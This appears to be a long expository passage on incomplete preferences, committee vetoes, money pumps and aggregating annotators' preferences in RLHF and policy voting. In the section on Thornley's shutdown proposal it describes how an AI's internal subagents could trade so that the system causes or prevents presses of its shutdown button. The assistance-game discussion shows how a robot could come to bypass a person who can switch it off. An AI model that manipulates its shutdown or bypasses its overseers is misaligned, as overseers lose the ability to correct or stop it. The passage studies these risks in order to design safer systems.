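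Wentworth handles path dependence by splitting each state according to the path that led to it. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after visiting Washington, but Boston to New York after visiting Philadelphia. Her preferences are consistent if "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" count as different outcomes. She can never swap one for the other, so she needs no preference between them, and a committee can represent the resulting ranking, with the number of members given by the ranking's order dimension.

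Sometimes a refusal to switch reflects this kind of history. Before having a child, a person may have no preference among the children she might have. Afterwards she would refuse to swap her child for another one and a small sum of money, and nobody would say she had wasted an opportunity. Similarly, taking a model away from hospitals that rely on it is a different outcome from never having given it to them. The scores in the table would have to reflect such differences. If they already do, and the members still veto each other's offers, the vetoes can leave both of them worse off.

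### The contract argument

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind about whether such committees are stable. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, develops an objection by the AI researcher Nate Soares. Members who expect to veto each other's offers can often gain by signing a contract beforehand.

Suppose the board will soon receive a single offer to change policy, and either L or P will be in force when it arrives, with equal chances. If L is in force, the offer will be to switch to P, which Benefit would veto. If P is in force, the offer will be to switch to S, which Safety would veto. The contract obliges both of them to accept.

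| Policy in force | Offer | Result with vetoes | Result with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (chance ½) | P | L: 6 and 5 | P: 0 and 10 |
| P (chance ½) | S | P: 0 and 10 | S: 7 and 6 |
| Average for Benefit and Safety | | 3 and 7.5 | 3.5 and 8 |

The chance of ending up with a pause is one half with or without the contract. The contract only replaces the other possible outcome, L, with S, which both members prefer to L.

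A simple exchange of vetoes doesn't always work. If the chance of starting at L is only ¼, vetoes give Benefit 1.5 and Safety 8.75 on average. Accepting both offers would give them 5.25 and 7, so Safety would refuse to sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. Benefit gives up its veto for certain, while Safety gives up its veto with probability ⅓, decided by a random draw at signing. The chance of a pause is then ¼ + ¾ × ⅔ = ¾, as it was with vetoes, and the remaining ¼ is S instead of L. Benefit now expects 1.75 and Safety 9.

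This can work whenever the committee ranks B above A and leaves C unranked against both, which Wentworth and Lorell call strong incompleteness. Here A is L, B is S and C is P. The contract adds a preference for C over A with some probability, and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more frequent, and raising the second makes it less frequent. Both effects are continuous, so some pair of probabilities, not both zero, leaves C exactly as frequent as before, and the only net change is that B sometimes replaces A.

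If a ranking has gaps but no strong incompleteness, a utility function can represent it. To see why, suppose the committee ranks x above y and leaves z unranked against x. It must then rank z against y, since otherwise z would be unranked against both. It must also put z above y, because if y were above z, then x would be above z by transitivity. Unranked options therefore fall into groups, with every option in a higher group above every option in a lower one, and numbering the groups gives a utility function. In the randomised contract, Safety might keep its veto after the draw. The board then places both P and S above L and has a gap only between P and S, so it can score L at 1 and the other two at 2. (R would need a further contract.)

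Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only committees that maximise a utility function are stable, because any other committee can gain from another contract. They offer this as an intuitive sketch and hope somebody will make it rigorous.

If the completed ranking also covers lotteries and satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, Harsanyi's theorem requires it to rank options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The order S, P, L requires a weight on Benefit between 4/11 and 5/11. The randomised contract requires a weight of exactly 4/11, where P and S tie, because at any other weight the board would prefer one of them and would not leave the choice to a draw. By trading vetoes, the members have implicitly agreed on relative weights for their utilities, which they may never have discussed.

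Other contracts would also leave both members better off than keeping the vetoes. In the case with equal chances, if Benefit gives up its veto for certain, both members gain as long as Safety gives up its own with a probability above 6/7. Safety will want the lowest probability it can get and Benefit the highest. Wentworth and Lorell accept that this leaves a bargaining problem, and that the committee can end up keeping its vetoes if bargaining fails.

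### Is the contract better in every case?

When the two members are different people, each has a reason to sign the contract, because each expects half a unit more. For one regulator who is undecided between two outlooks, the case for signing depends on how she judges gambles. If L is in force, the contract gives her P instead, and if P is in force, it gives her S instead. She cannot rank P against L or S against P, so she knows in advance that she won't prefer the contract's result to what the vetoes would have given her.

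Hare's case has this structure. Under his principle Recognition, she may keep the vetoes. Stochastic dominance requires the contract, because even chances of P and S are at least as likely to reach any standard as even chances of P and L. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) defends stochastic dominance and rejects Statewise Maximality, which judges gambles one state at a time. If that is right, the contract argument applies to a single undecided agent as well as to a group. Negative Dominance does not conflict with this argument, because one possible result of the contract, S, is better than one possible result of the vetoes, L.

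### What the members must know and be able to enforce

The contract depends on how often each offer will come. Suppose the members sign the simple contract for one offer, but a second one arrives, and a board that has already moved from L to P is offered S. Every path now ends at S, and Safety gets 6 instead of the 7.5 it would have got with vetoes. A contract written for two offers could prevent this by letting Safety keep its veto with probability ½, which restores the averages of 3.5 and 8.

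The members must also have similar beliefs. If Benefit is 90 per cent sure that L will be in force and Safety is 90 per cent sure that P will be, each expects to make most of the concessions, and no choice of probabilities makes both willing to sign. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help, since people who disagree about the future can usually find a bet they both like.

Some swaps may never be offered. If R means publishing the model for anyone to download, the board can move to R but not back, so no contract can include a swap from R to S or P. The members could rank R against the other two, but the part of the ranking about leaving R would never affect what they do.

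Somebody also has to enforce the contract, because once the members learn that L is in force, Benefit loses 6 units by keeping its promise. An undecided person has to find another way to bind herself, while the designer of an AI system might build the commitment in. Before signing, each member also has a reason to exaggerate how much its veto is worth. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile sale. So the members may fail to agree on a contract that would help both of them.

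*Why Not Subagents?* argues that if a market has no representative agent, its traders are missing gains, and a third party could arrange the contracts and take a share. It challenges economists to explain why nobody has grown rich this way. Much of the reason may be the costs of finding out what people want and holding them to their promises. If so, the challenge does not show that real markets have complete preferences.

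Finally, the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they respond to offers. Wentworth and Lorell call this inconsistent myopia and think it is realistic when a designer, evolution or a training process shapes a system in advance and the system then responds to each offer separately. Members who always look ahead would value a policy partly for what it might lead to. For example, at L, Benefit would accept P as a step towards S, but only if it could trust Safety not to veto the move from P to S.

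### Changing the veto rule instead

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks the loss comes from the vetoes, not from the gaps in the committee's preferences. A committee with gaps can follow a different rule without changing its preferences.

His reply concerns money pumps, which Gustafsson (2022) uses in *Money-Pump Arguments* to argue that rational preferences must be complete. In one relevant kind of sequence, the board starts with S, can swap it for P, and can then swap P for L. In the other, it starts with L, can swap it for P, and can then swap P for S.

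| Sequence of offers | Accept or refuse unranked offers at will | Veto rule | Thornley's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, then P, then L | S, P or L | S | S or P |
| L, then P, then S | L, P or S | L | P or S |

The veto rule stops the board from sliding from S to L in the first sequence, but in the second it keeps the board at L, even though the board could have had S.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley proposes that an agent should never settle on an option that it likes less than one it turned down earlier. After giving up S for P, the board would refuse L. Thornley later extended the policy to future offers as the Caprice Rule. Under this rule, the board must not carry out a sequence of swaps if another available sequence has a result that every member ranks at least as high and at least one member ranks higher. It may choose freely among the remaining sequences. In the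 second case, it must accept P, and can then keep P or go on to S.

The Caprice Rule can also achieve what the contract achieves, if the board applies it early enough. Before the members know whether L or P is in force, a plan to accept both offers beats a plan to veto both, 3.5 to 3 and 8 to 7.5, so the rule excludes vetoing both. If they start planning only after they learn which one is in force, staying with it breaks no rule, because the only alternative is unranked against it. The board therefore needs to plan in advance and stick to the plan, which is much like signing a contract.

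Gustafsson objects to the first part of Thornley's policy. A board that has moved from S to P and is now offered L can choose only between P and L, and L is not worse than P. Gustafsson argues that the board's earlier chance to have S gives it no reason to refuse L now. He relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational choice at any point depends only on what lies ahead. His book defends this principle against proposals like Thornley's.

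This is a serious objection to the policy as a standard of rationality, but it has less force against a prediction about AI systems. Thornley distinguishes the two claims. Philosophers usually argue that rationality requires complete preferences, while some AI researchers argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have them. Money-pump arguments support the researchers' claim only if such systems will ignore options they have passed up, and a designer could build a system that remembers those options. A board can also keep track of the options it has passed up by checking its minutes before it votes.

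### When the board does not know what is coming

Wentworth objected that the Caprice Rule requires the board to know which offers will come. The board does know this in a simple diagram with two choices, but in a world with many possible trades, an agent can look far ahead and still be unsure what anyone will offer it.

Thornley answers that the board can predict what it would do at each later point and choose between the resulting lotteries. Suppose L is in force and the board is offered P, with an even chance of being offered S afterwards. If the board would take S whenever it could, accepting P gives it an even chance of ending up with P or S, which is worth 3.5 to Benefit and 8 to Safety. L is worth 6 to Benefit and 5 to Safety, so the members disagree, and the board may keep L.

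One might reply that accepting P is still better. If the offer of S comes, the board will have S instead of L. If it doesn't, the board will have P instead of L, which is not a loss by its ranking. But a general rule to this effect, which prefers a plan if its result is sometimes better and otherwise unranked, leads to a cycle. Let R+ and P+ be slightly better versions of release and pause, and R− and P− slightly worse ones, with every release still unranked against every pause. The rule would then prefer:

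1. P to a coin toss between P− and R+,
2. that toss to R,
3. R to a coin toss between R− and P+,
4. that toss to P.

A board that followed this rule could be led through a series of choices back to where it started, which is the fault that money-pump arguments are meant to expose. Thornley is right to reject the rule, so staying at L is defensible here.

Thornley argues that a board that does not look ahead at all will never learn what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. The remaining case is the one Wentworth and Lorell had in mind, in which a far-sighted designer shapes a short-sighted system. Thornley argues that filling gaps in the system's preferences then helps only if the designer expects some sequences more often than others. Suppose the system must choose between R and P. In the first scenario, choosing P would let it swap to R+ later. In the second,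 choosing R would let it swap to P+ later. The system misses an improvement if it picks R in the first scenario or P in the second. If the scenarios are equally likely, the chance of a miss is ½ whatever the designer tells it to pick. If the first has a chance of 0.6, always picking P lowers the chance of a miss to 0.4. But it also rules out ever ending up with R or P+, and the designer may not regard the new mixture of results as better.

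The contract argument therefore shows that a designer can improve on short-sighted vetoes when the offers have the right structure and the designer knows how often each offer comes up, but not that such an improvement exists for every committee with gaps.

### Petersen's theorem

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalised the defence of gaps as a set of theorems. It calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if they never even permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. An agent with both properties is invulnerable. The veto rule makes a committee unexploitable but not opportunistic.

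The theorems concern a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point the agent looks at the complete plans still open to it. It may follow a plan if two conditions hold:

- The plan is undominated among those now available. (If the agent's preferences are not transitive, the rule also discards any plan that is exactly as good as a discarded one.)
- No other plan that passes this test was better than it at an earlier point.

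The second condition only breaks ties and gaps, so the rule never makes the agent choose an option it likes less than an available alternative.

The results don't require the agent's preferences to be transitive, only that no cycle of its "at least as good as" judgements contains a strict preference. If the agent knows all the offers to come, it will finish with an option that was undominated at the start, even if it reconsiders its plan at every step. Every such option also remains possible, so the rule does not implicitly favour one of them.

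When there are chance events, the agent's judgements about its plans remain consistent over time if three further conditions hold. Its preferences between ways of continuing must not change along the way. It must evaluate a plan by weighting what the plan does in each event by that event's probability, separately for each of its utility functions. The probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. An agent that works backwards from the last choice to the first does not need the third condition.

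Petersen also asks whether the rule gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences, which is called trammelling. If the agent knows the full tree of possible offers, the argument against trammelling is conceptual. The agent chooses among several permissible plans at the start, and later following one does not mean that it had to. If the agent can receive offers it did not foresee, some gaps may close in practice. Suppose the board turns down S in favour of P and is then unexpectedly offered L in exchange for P. The rule makes the board refuse, as though it preferred P to L.

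Petersen proves limits on how far the process can go with surprises of this kind, provided there are no chance events. If new stages of the decision bring no new options, no gap closes. If they do bring new options, the agent can still choose freely among options that are unranked against each other and not worse than any other option. For the original board, R, S and P are such options, so no number of surprises will force the board to treat one of them as better than another.

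A second result guarantees at least as many such free options as there are classes of comparable options. The four policies form three classes, {S, L}, {R} and {P}. But the result assumes that if x can be ranked against y, and y against z, then x can be ranked against z. This assumption fails if the board adds an option that both members rank last, because R and P can each be ranked against that option but not against each other. It also fails when the board ranks all lotteries over the four policies by the unanimity rule. The second guarantee is therefore of little use to committees like this one, although the first does not depend on that assumption.

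### Does a plan amount to a utility function?

In the discussion that follows *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". The agent picks one permissible plan at the start, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, regardless of whether other plans were permissible.

Thornley has a practical reason to care about behaviour, because his work on gaps is part of a proposal for AI systems that do not resist shutdown. Such a system would rank outcomes with the same shutdown time, but have a gap between outcomes with different shutdown times. It would then have no reason to spend resources on causing or preventing a press of the shutdown button. Wentworth pictures the system as a committee of two members, one concerned with what happens if someone presses the button and the other with what happens if nobody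 does. The two could trade, so that the system arranges for the button to be pressed where that is worth most to the first member and prevents it where that is worth most to the second. If they make this deal before the system acts, a fixed plan offers no protection, because the plan already includes interfering with the button.

Petersen replies that the theorems do not assume that the agent has members. A single agent with incomplete preferences need not contain members who could trade, and it has no reason to imitate such a trade, because it already avoids every plan that it ranks below another available plan. Petersen agrees that collusion would be the first major obstacle to building such an agent out of several parts, and accepts that the rule alone does not make a system safe to shut down. Thornley's proposal adds requirements on how the system treats shifts in probability between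 shutdown times, and in 2023 Petersen had not yet worked out how the rule would interact with all of them.

Another participant in the discussion argues the same point using the sequence from L to P to S. If the board knows that S will follow, the rule forces it to give up L for P, although the two are unranked. Petersen answers that the board can still end with either P or S. Both are correct, because the board remains free to choose the final result but not the steps that lead to it. For a shutdown button, the steps may matter as much as the result.

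The small-improvement test shows why a plan is still not the same as a utility function. A board with gaps in its preferences, offered S, L and P, will choose S or P but never L, as it would if S and P were tied. But if it is offered S, P and P+, it may still choose S, which a tie would rule out. No single utility function predicts the board's possible choices in both cases.

Wentworth's objection is therefore strongest when a system makes one plan that covers everything it will ever do. After that, an observer can always find complete preferences that fit what it did. The objection is weaker when the system makes new choices as it meets new problems, because gaps in its preferences can then show up in its behaviour again. Petersen has shown that gaps need not lead to waste, but has not shown that training would produce a system that follows the right rule, or that the system would leave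 its gaps alone. Filling a gap often leaves the agent no worse off by its own standards, so the theorems showing that it can avoid loss give it no reason to resist the change.

For a company's board, trading vetoes is less worrying and often sensible. Suppose the company has two models, one under limited release and the other paused, and each member adds its utilities for the two models. Benefit currently gets 6 + 0 = 6 and Safety gets 5 + 10 = 15. If Benefit lets the board pause the first model, and Safety lets it begin a staged release of the second, Benefit gets 0 + 7 = 7 and Safety gets 10 + 6 = 16. Neither member has to gamble on which policy will be in force, and the board can make both changes on the same day, so neither has to trust the other for long. If the company had only one model and it was already paused, the members would have no such trade to make.

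## Many people's preferences in the training of AI systems

Nobody can vote on every rule that a chatbot might follow. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers instead show people, called annotators, pairs of replies, ask which one is better, and train the chatbot on the answers. Annotators often disagree, so the training has to combine their preferences, even if nobody at the company has thought about an aggregation rule.

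### One reward for everyone

The usual method fits a single reward function r, which gives each reply a number. It assumes that

probability that an annotator prefers reply y to reply z = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators split evenly between two replies with equal rewards, and 73 per cent of them prefer the higher-reward reply when the gap is 1. Developers look for the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable. They then train the chatbot to give high-reward replies more often, without letting its behaviour change too much.

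The model treats an annotator's dissent as noise around a judgement that everyone shares. This is reasonable when annotators mostly agree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when annotators hold different values, fitting a single reward settles a conflict between them.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a company should do with its new model, and four candidate replies recommend R (release now), S (staged release), L (limited release) and P (pause). Half the annotators rank the replies according to Benefit, and half according to Safety. All of them prefer S to L, and they split evenly on every other pair. No rewards can reproduce these proportions, because R would need the same reward as both S and L, while S would need a higher reward than L. The best fit gives S a reward of 0.53, R and P a reward of 0, and L a reward of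 −0.53. It predicts that 74 per cent of annotators prefer S to L and 63 per cent prefer S to R, but the actual figures are 100 and 50 per cent.

Under the unanimity rule, five of the six pairs were gaps. The fitted reward turns four of them into preferences and the fifth, between R and P, into a tie.

The resulting order is the same one that the Borda count gave the board. At the best fit, no small change in any reply's reward improves the fit, which requires each reply's total predicted wins to equal its total actual wins. For S, the predicted shares are 0.74, 0.63 and 0.63, and the actual ones are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Both add up to 2. A reply with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so the rewards rank the replies by their actual wins, as Borda does. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found the underlying identity in 1929 while working on tournament results.

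The theorem assumes that the developers know how annotators split on every pair and that each reply can have any reward. Training departs from these assumptions in several ways. For example, many developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before fitting. The fit then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win.

Like any Borda count, the fit also depends on which other replies are in the comparison set. This is a bigger problem for chatbots than for boards, because a model may generate twenty paraphrases of one answer and only two of another. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed weighting each reply by how much of the space of possible replies lies closest to it, so that the paraphrases split one weight among them. They proved that adding a near-copy then hardly changes the rewards. But someone still has to decide how to measure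 the distance between replies.

The reward function must also score replies that no annotator has seen, so it calculates rewards from features that replies have in common. As a result, it can violate even the Pareto condition. In an extreme case where length is the only feature and annotators preferred the longer reply in nearly every comparison, the fitted function would give longer replies higher rewards, even in a pair where everyone preferred the shorter one. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that rewards calculated as a weighted sum of fixed features can fail this way under a broad class of fitting methods, including the usual one.

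Further training then magnifies the fitted differences in r. In the ideal case, the chance of each reply becomes proportional to its original chance times e^(βr), where the developers set β. If the chatbot originally gave the four replies equally often, it recommends S 40 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99 per cent of the time at β = 10. At β = 10 it almost never recommends R or P, although each is considered best by half the annotators.

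S is a sensible compromise on the board's original scores, but the comparisons do not contain those scores. If both camps valued S at 1 instead of 7 and 6, with L just below it, they would rank the replies in the same order and the fit would be the same, but both would much prefer a coin toss between R and P to S.

### What a forced choice leaves out

An even split between R and S can also come from annotators who have no preference. They may all think the replies equally good, or they may be unable to rank them and pick one because the form requires an answer. With one comparison per annotator, the data in either case would look the same as if half the annotators firmly preferred R and half firmly preferred S.

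Asking annotators the same question again helps identify firm camps, whose members will repeat their answers while the others will often switch. The small-improvement test can then separate ties from gaps among those who switch. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out which types of annotator a population contains.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) suggests that an annotator who cannot rank two replies may combine her competing utilities in her head, using weights that she never reports, instead of tossing a mental coin. Suppose the undecided regulator does this, and each time her weight on benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She picks S over R whenever the weight is below 2/3, which happens two times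 out of three. A fit to that pair alone would give S a reward 0.69 higher than R's, as if she mildly preferred S, when in fact she cannot rank the two.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between options she cannot rank will look error-prone, because she may reverse her choice when offered the same pair again. They study how an AI system acts on that impression. In an "assistance game", a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn it from her choices. The robot can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she either approves the proposal or switches the robot off. Whether it should defer depends on how well she chooses and how much the robot knows.

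| | Robot knows her utility | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | deferring is as good as the best alternative | deferring is always optimal |
| She sometimes errs | deferring is never optimal | deferring is optimal if her errors cost less than the robot's ignorance |

Forced choices can therefore move a person from the top row to the bottom one and give the robot a bad reason to bypass her. If she cannot rank R against S, she loses nothing by her own standards when she picks R on Monday and S on Tuesday, so the robot has no mistake to prevent.

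The same paper simulates 1,000 people who each give the robot 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best guess about a person's utility never deferred to that person, but robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The simulated people had complete preferences and made random errors, so the result supports modelling uncertainty but does not measure the harm of forcing people to choose between options they cannot rank.

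The alternative is to let people keep both options. In one of the paper's illustrations, a person has two hidden utility functions. One option scores 9.47 and 3.05 on them and another scores 9.1 and 8.88. She keeps both because each scores higher on one function. From 100 such choices among 60 options, the learning method recovered two functions that ranked the options as hers did, but it could not recover how strong her preferences were.

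### A fourth answer

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people say that two options are incomparable. Someone who watches two drives by a self-driving car can answer that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or she cannot rank them because one is faster and the other safer. Developers commonly discard comparisons of the last kind, but Drago and colleagues use them to find where a person's objectives conflict.

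Their model assumes that she scores each option on d objectives, and it works with the differences between the two options' scores. Each answer gets a number:

- "First is better": half the sum of the differences.
- "Second is better": the same number with the opposite sign.
- "Equally good": a constant α.
- "Incomparable": γ√d times the standard deviation of the differences, plus a constant β (unrelated to the β above).

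The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to that answer's number. When the differences have opposite signs, their standard deviation is large, which makes the answer "incomparable" more likely.

Suppose the undecided regulator uses Benefit's and Safety's scores as her two objectives, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. When she compares R with S, the differences are 3 and −6, and she answers "incomparable" with probability 79% and "S is better" with probability 15%. When she compares S with L, both differences are 1, so there is no spread, and she answers "S is better" with probability 47% and "incomparable" with probability 17%.

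Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes learning harder. The label does not show which option is better on which objective, so two opposite explanations fit it equally well, while an explanation between them, with the options about equal on both objectives, fits it badly. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the clear cases has a convex loss, meaning one without local minima where training can get stuck short of the best solution. Their bound on the resulting error includes a term that is proportional to the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the true optimum.

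The number of objectives also affects what one can learn about them. One can always recover their sum. With two objectives, one can also recover each objective, except for which is which and how far apart they lie. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers. This affects which policies the system can safely recommend. With two objectives, a policy that is best under some weights on the learned objectives is also best under some weights on the real ones. With three, this guarantee is only approximate for lopsided weights, and with more than three it covers only weights that are close to equal.

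These theorems apply to one person whose number of objectives the developers already know. Annotators like Benefit and Safety disagree about R and S, but neither would ever answer "incomparable", because each has a firm preference. To record their disagreement, the developers must note who gave which answer.

### Policies as points

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) keeps the members separate throughout. It assumes that each member has her own reward function, which one might learn from her behaviour, and asks which single policy the system should follow. Adding up the reward functions would make the winner depend on the members' scales, as before. Voting avoids this, but there are too many policies to list on a ballot. Even a small system with 243 situations and 6 possible actions has about 10^189 policies that never randomise.

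Their solution is to replace counting policies with measuring volumes.

1. *Describe the environment.* A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. The members share all of these and differ only in their rewards.
2. *Turn each policy into a point.* The coordinates are the long-run shares of time that the system spends in each state taking each action. If it spends 30 per cent of its time in some state and takes a certain action there half the time, that coordinate is 0.15.
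3. *Collect the points.* The shares cannot be negative, they add up to 1, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves. These are linear conditions, so the possible points form a solid with flat faces, the state-action occupancy polytope. Each point in it can be turned back into a policy.
4. *Read each member's ranking as volumes.* Her average reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so policies that she likes equally lie on a flat slice through the polytope. The rank of a policy is the share of the volume on the worse side of its slice. This is also the chance that she prefers it to a policy drawn at random from the polytope.

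The simplest case has only one state. Suppose a system keeps receiving the same kind of sensitive question and can answer in full, answer with safeguards, or refuse. These actions score 10, 7 and 0 on Benefit and 0, 6 and 10 on Safety, as R, S and P did. A policy is then a set of three probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle with one action at each corner. Always answering with safeguards scores higher than 70 per cent of the triangle on Benefit and higher than 60 per cent on Safety. Tripling Safety's scores changes neither figure.

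Familiar voting rules can be applied directly to the committee. The *Borda* winner is the policy with the highest total of the members' ranks. Under *approval* voting, each member approves of every policy above some threshold, and the policy with the most approvals wins. At a threshold of 60 per cent, both members approve of always using safeguards. At 80 per cent, full answers and refusals each get one approval, and no policy gets two.

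A policy's *quantile fairness* depends on the member who ranks it lowest. A policy is 50 per cent quantile fair if every member prefers it to at least half the polytope. The rule chooses a policy with the highest such percentage.

The *proportional veto core* lets each group of members veto a share of the policies equal to its share of the membership. With two members, this rules out any policy that either ranks in the bottom half, along with any policy that is worse for both than some alternative. This leaves a range of policies. To pick one, Alamdari and colleagues let each member in turn cut away the part of the polytope she likes least, and take what is left at the end.

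| Rule | Answers in the example | Benefit's rank | Safety's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | always with safeguards | 70% | 60% |
| Maximum quantile fairness | safeguards 95%, refuse 5% | 64% | 64% |
| Veto core, if Benefit cuts first | safeguards 85%, refuse 15% | 50% | 71% |
| Veto core, if Safety cuts first | safeguards 91%, full answer 9% | 75% | 50% |

Cutting second is an advantage here, because that member ends up close to the best policy that the other's veto allows.

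Quantile fairness guarantees a policy that ranks above at least 1/e of the polytope, or about 37 per cent, for every member, however many members there are and whatever they want. The policy at the polytope's centre of gravity meets this bound, because a 1960 theorem by Branko Grünbaum shows that any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex solid leaves at least that share on each side. In the triangle, this policy takes each action a third of the time and ranks at 46 per cent for Benefit and 47 per cent for Safety. Because it does not depend on the members' preferences, the guarantee is only a minimum, and quantile fairness usually does better.

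Using volumes makes the result independent of the members' scales, but it then depends on how the designer describes the actions. If the designer lists two wordings of the refusal as separate actions, the triangle becomes a pyramid in which refusals take up a larger share of the space. Safety's rank for always using safeguards then drops from 60 to 36 per cent, although no member's preferences have changed. The fairest policy now refuses 31 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. This is the same problem as with paraphrased replies, and a designer who wanted more refusals could exploit it.

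### Monitoring warehouses

Some of these rules are hard to compute. Finding the policy that is the outright favourite of the most members is intractable in general, even to approximate, and so is approval voting with a threshold above 7/8. The difficulty of the Borda rule is unknown. Maximum quantile fairness is easier, because a computer can guess a percentage, check by linear programming whether some policy reaches it for everyone, and adjust the guess.

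Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who watches over five warehouses. At each step, the inspector can visit one warehouse or none, so there are six actions. Each warehouse is normal, risky or having an incident, which gives the 243 states. An unvisited warehouse deteriorates with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 at each step. Members care about different warehouses, and the experimenters deliberately drew the scale of each member's penalties at random. They sampled 500,000 policies to estimate the volumes.

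The results below are averages over ten simulated instances. Each member's returns are rescaled so that her worst policy gets 0 and her best gets 1. The Gini index measures inequality between the members' rescaled returns. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of those returns, so it falls sharply if any member does very badly.

| Rule | Gini, 5 members | Nash welfare, 5 members | Gini, 10 members | Nash welfare, 10 members |
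|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, 80% threshold | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval, 90% threshold | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Maximum quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Each member of the five-member committee cares about a different warehouse, while members of the ten-member committee care about random, often overlapping sets of warehouses. The sum of rewards did badly because it almost ignored one member. Quantile fairness produced the most equal results, though with ten members Borda had slightly higher Nash welfare.

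The comparison somewhat favours the volume-based rules. The experimenters gave the members arbitrary scales and then judged the results on rescaled ones, which is bound to hurt rules that use the original scales unchanged. The test also left out the obvious rival, relative utilitarianism, which adds up rescaled rewards. The experiment shows convincingly that voting over policies is feasible, but it is weaker evidence that voting is better than adding up rescaled rewards.

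### Training without a single reward

Each rule took less than ten minutes to run on the warehouses, but Alamdari and colleagues say the approach needs better algorithms to handle more than thousands of members, states and actions. A chatbot can face far more conversations than that. Procaccia has since worked on methods that suit language models better. The survey he co-wrote with Halpern and colleagues describes several that keep the pairwise comparisons but drop the single reward.

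Nash learning from human feedback scores one policy against another by the probability that a random annotator prefers its reply. The aim of training is to find the policy whose lowest score against any other policy is as high as possible. For a single question, the result is a maximal lottery, meaning a lottery over replies that no other lottery beats on average. If annotators are split equally between the views of Benefit, Auditor and Sceptic, whose majority preferences form a cycle, the system recommends R, S and P a third of the time each. If they are split between Benefit and Safety, every lottery over R, S and P is maximal and only L is excluded, as under the unanimity rule.

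There is also a welfare argument for Nash learning. Suppose each annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number η measures how reliably she picks the reply she likes better. Consider the ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy that training selects, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. As η grows, this ratio is at least about η for the Borda winner and may grow as fast as η². For Nash learning it is at most about η/2, and no other method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a lower ratio. The ratio still grows without limit, because very reliable annotators reveal which reply they prefer but not by how much.

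Another approach, proposed in 2025 by Halpern, Procaccia and two co-authors, is to fit a small ensemble of reward functions whose combined choices match the proportions in the data. For the annotators split between Benefit and Safety, two equally weighted reward functions match the data exactly, whereas the single reward function predicted 74 per cent when the true figure was 100. An ensemble is a committee of utilities, so very different sets of members can again fit the same data. Developers therefore should not assume that each reward function describes a real group of people.

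### Menus and who chooses from them

An ensemble of reward functions gives the developers one policy for each function, so they have to choose among several policies, whereas a single reward function gives them only one. Learning with several objectives also gives them a set of policies, one for each choice of weights.

A menu of policies can be short even when people disagree about the social welfare function itself. Suppose three policies give two members utilities of (10, 2), (7.5, 4) and (5, 5). The first has the highest average, the second the highest geometric mean, and the third the highest minimum. These criteria belong to one family, the power means, which runs from the average to the minimum as concern for the worst-off member increases. A portfolio is a set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every criterion in such a family. The second policy alone achieves at least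 80 per cent of the best value under each criterion. Adding the third raises this to about 96 per cent, so the decision-makers can choose between just these two.

| Method | Output | Who settles the remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | one policy | the developers, through the candidate replies and the strength of training |
| Nash learning | one policy, often randomised | chance, each time the system replies |
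| Borda, approval or quantile fairness by volume | one policy | the designer who picks the rule and lists the actions |
| Proportional veto core | a range of policies | whoever decides the order of the cuts |
| Several objectives | one policy for each set of weights | whoever sets the weights |
| Reward ensemble | one policy for each reward function | the user, the developers or a random draw |
| Portfolio | a short list | whoever has authority over the system |

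Letting users choose works well for matters that affect only them, such as whether a chatbot is blunt or gentle. It does not address Safety's objection that some users might use full answers to sensitive questions to harm other people, because those users would choose Benefit's policy of giving full answers.

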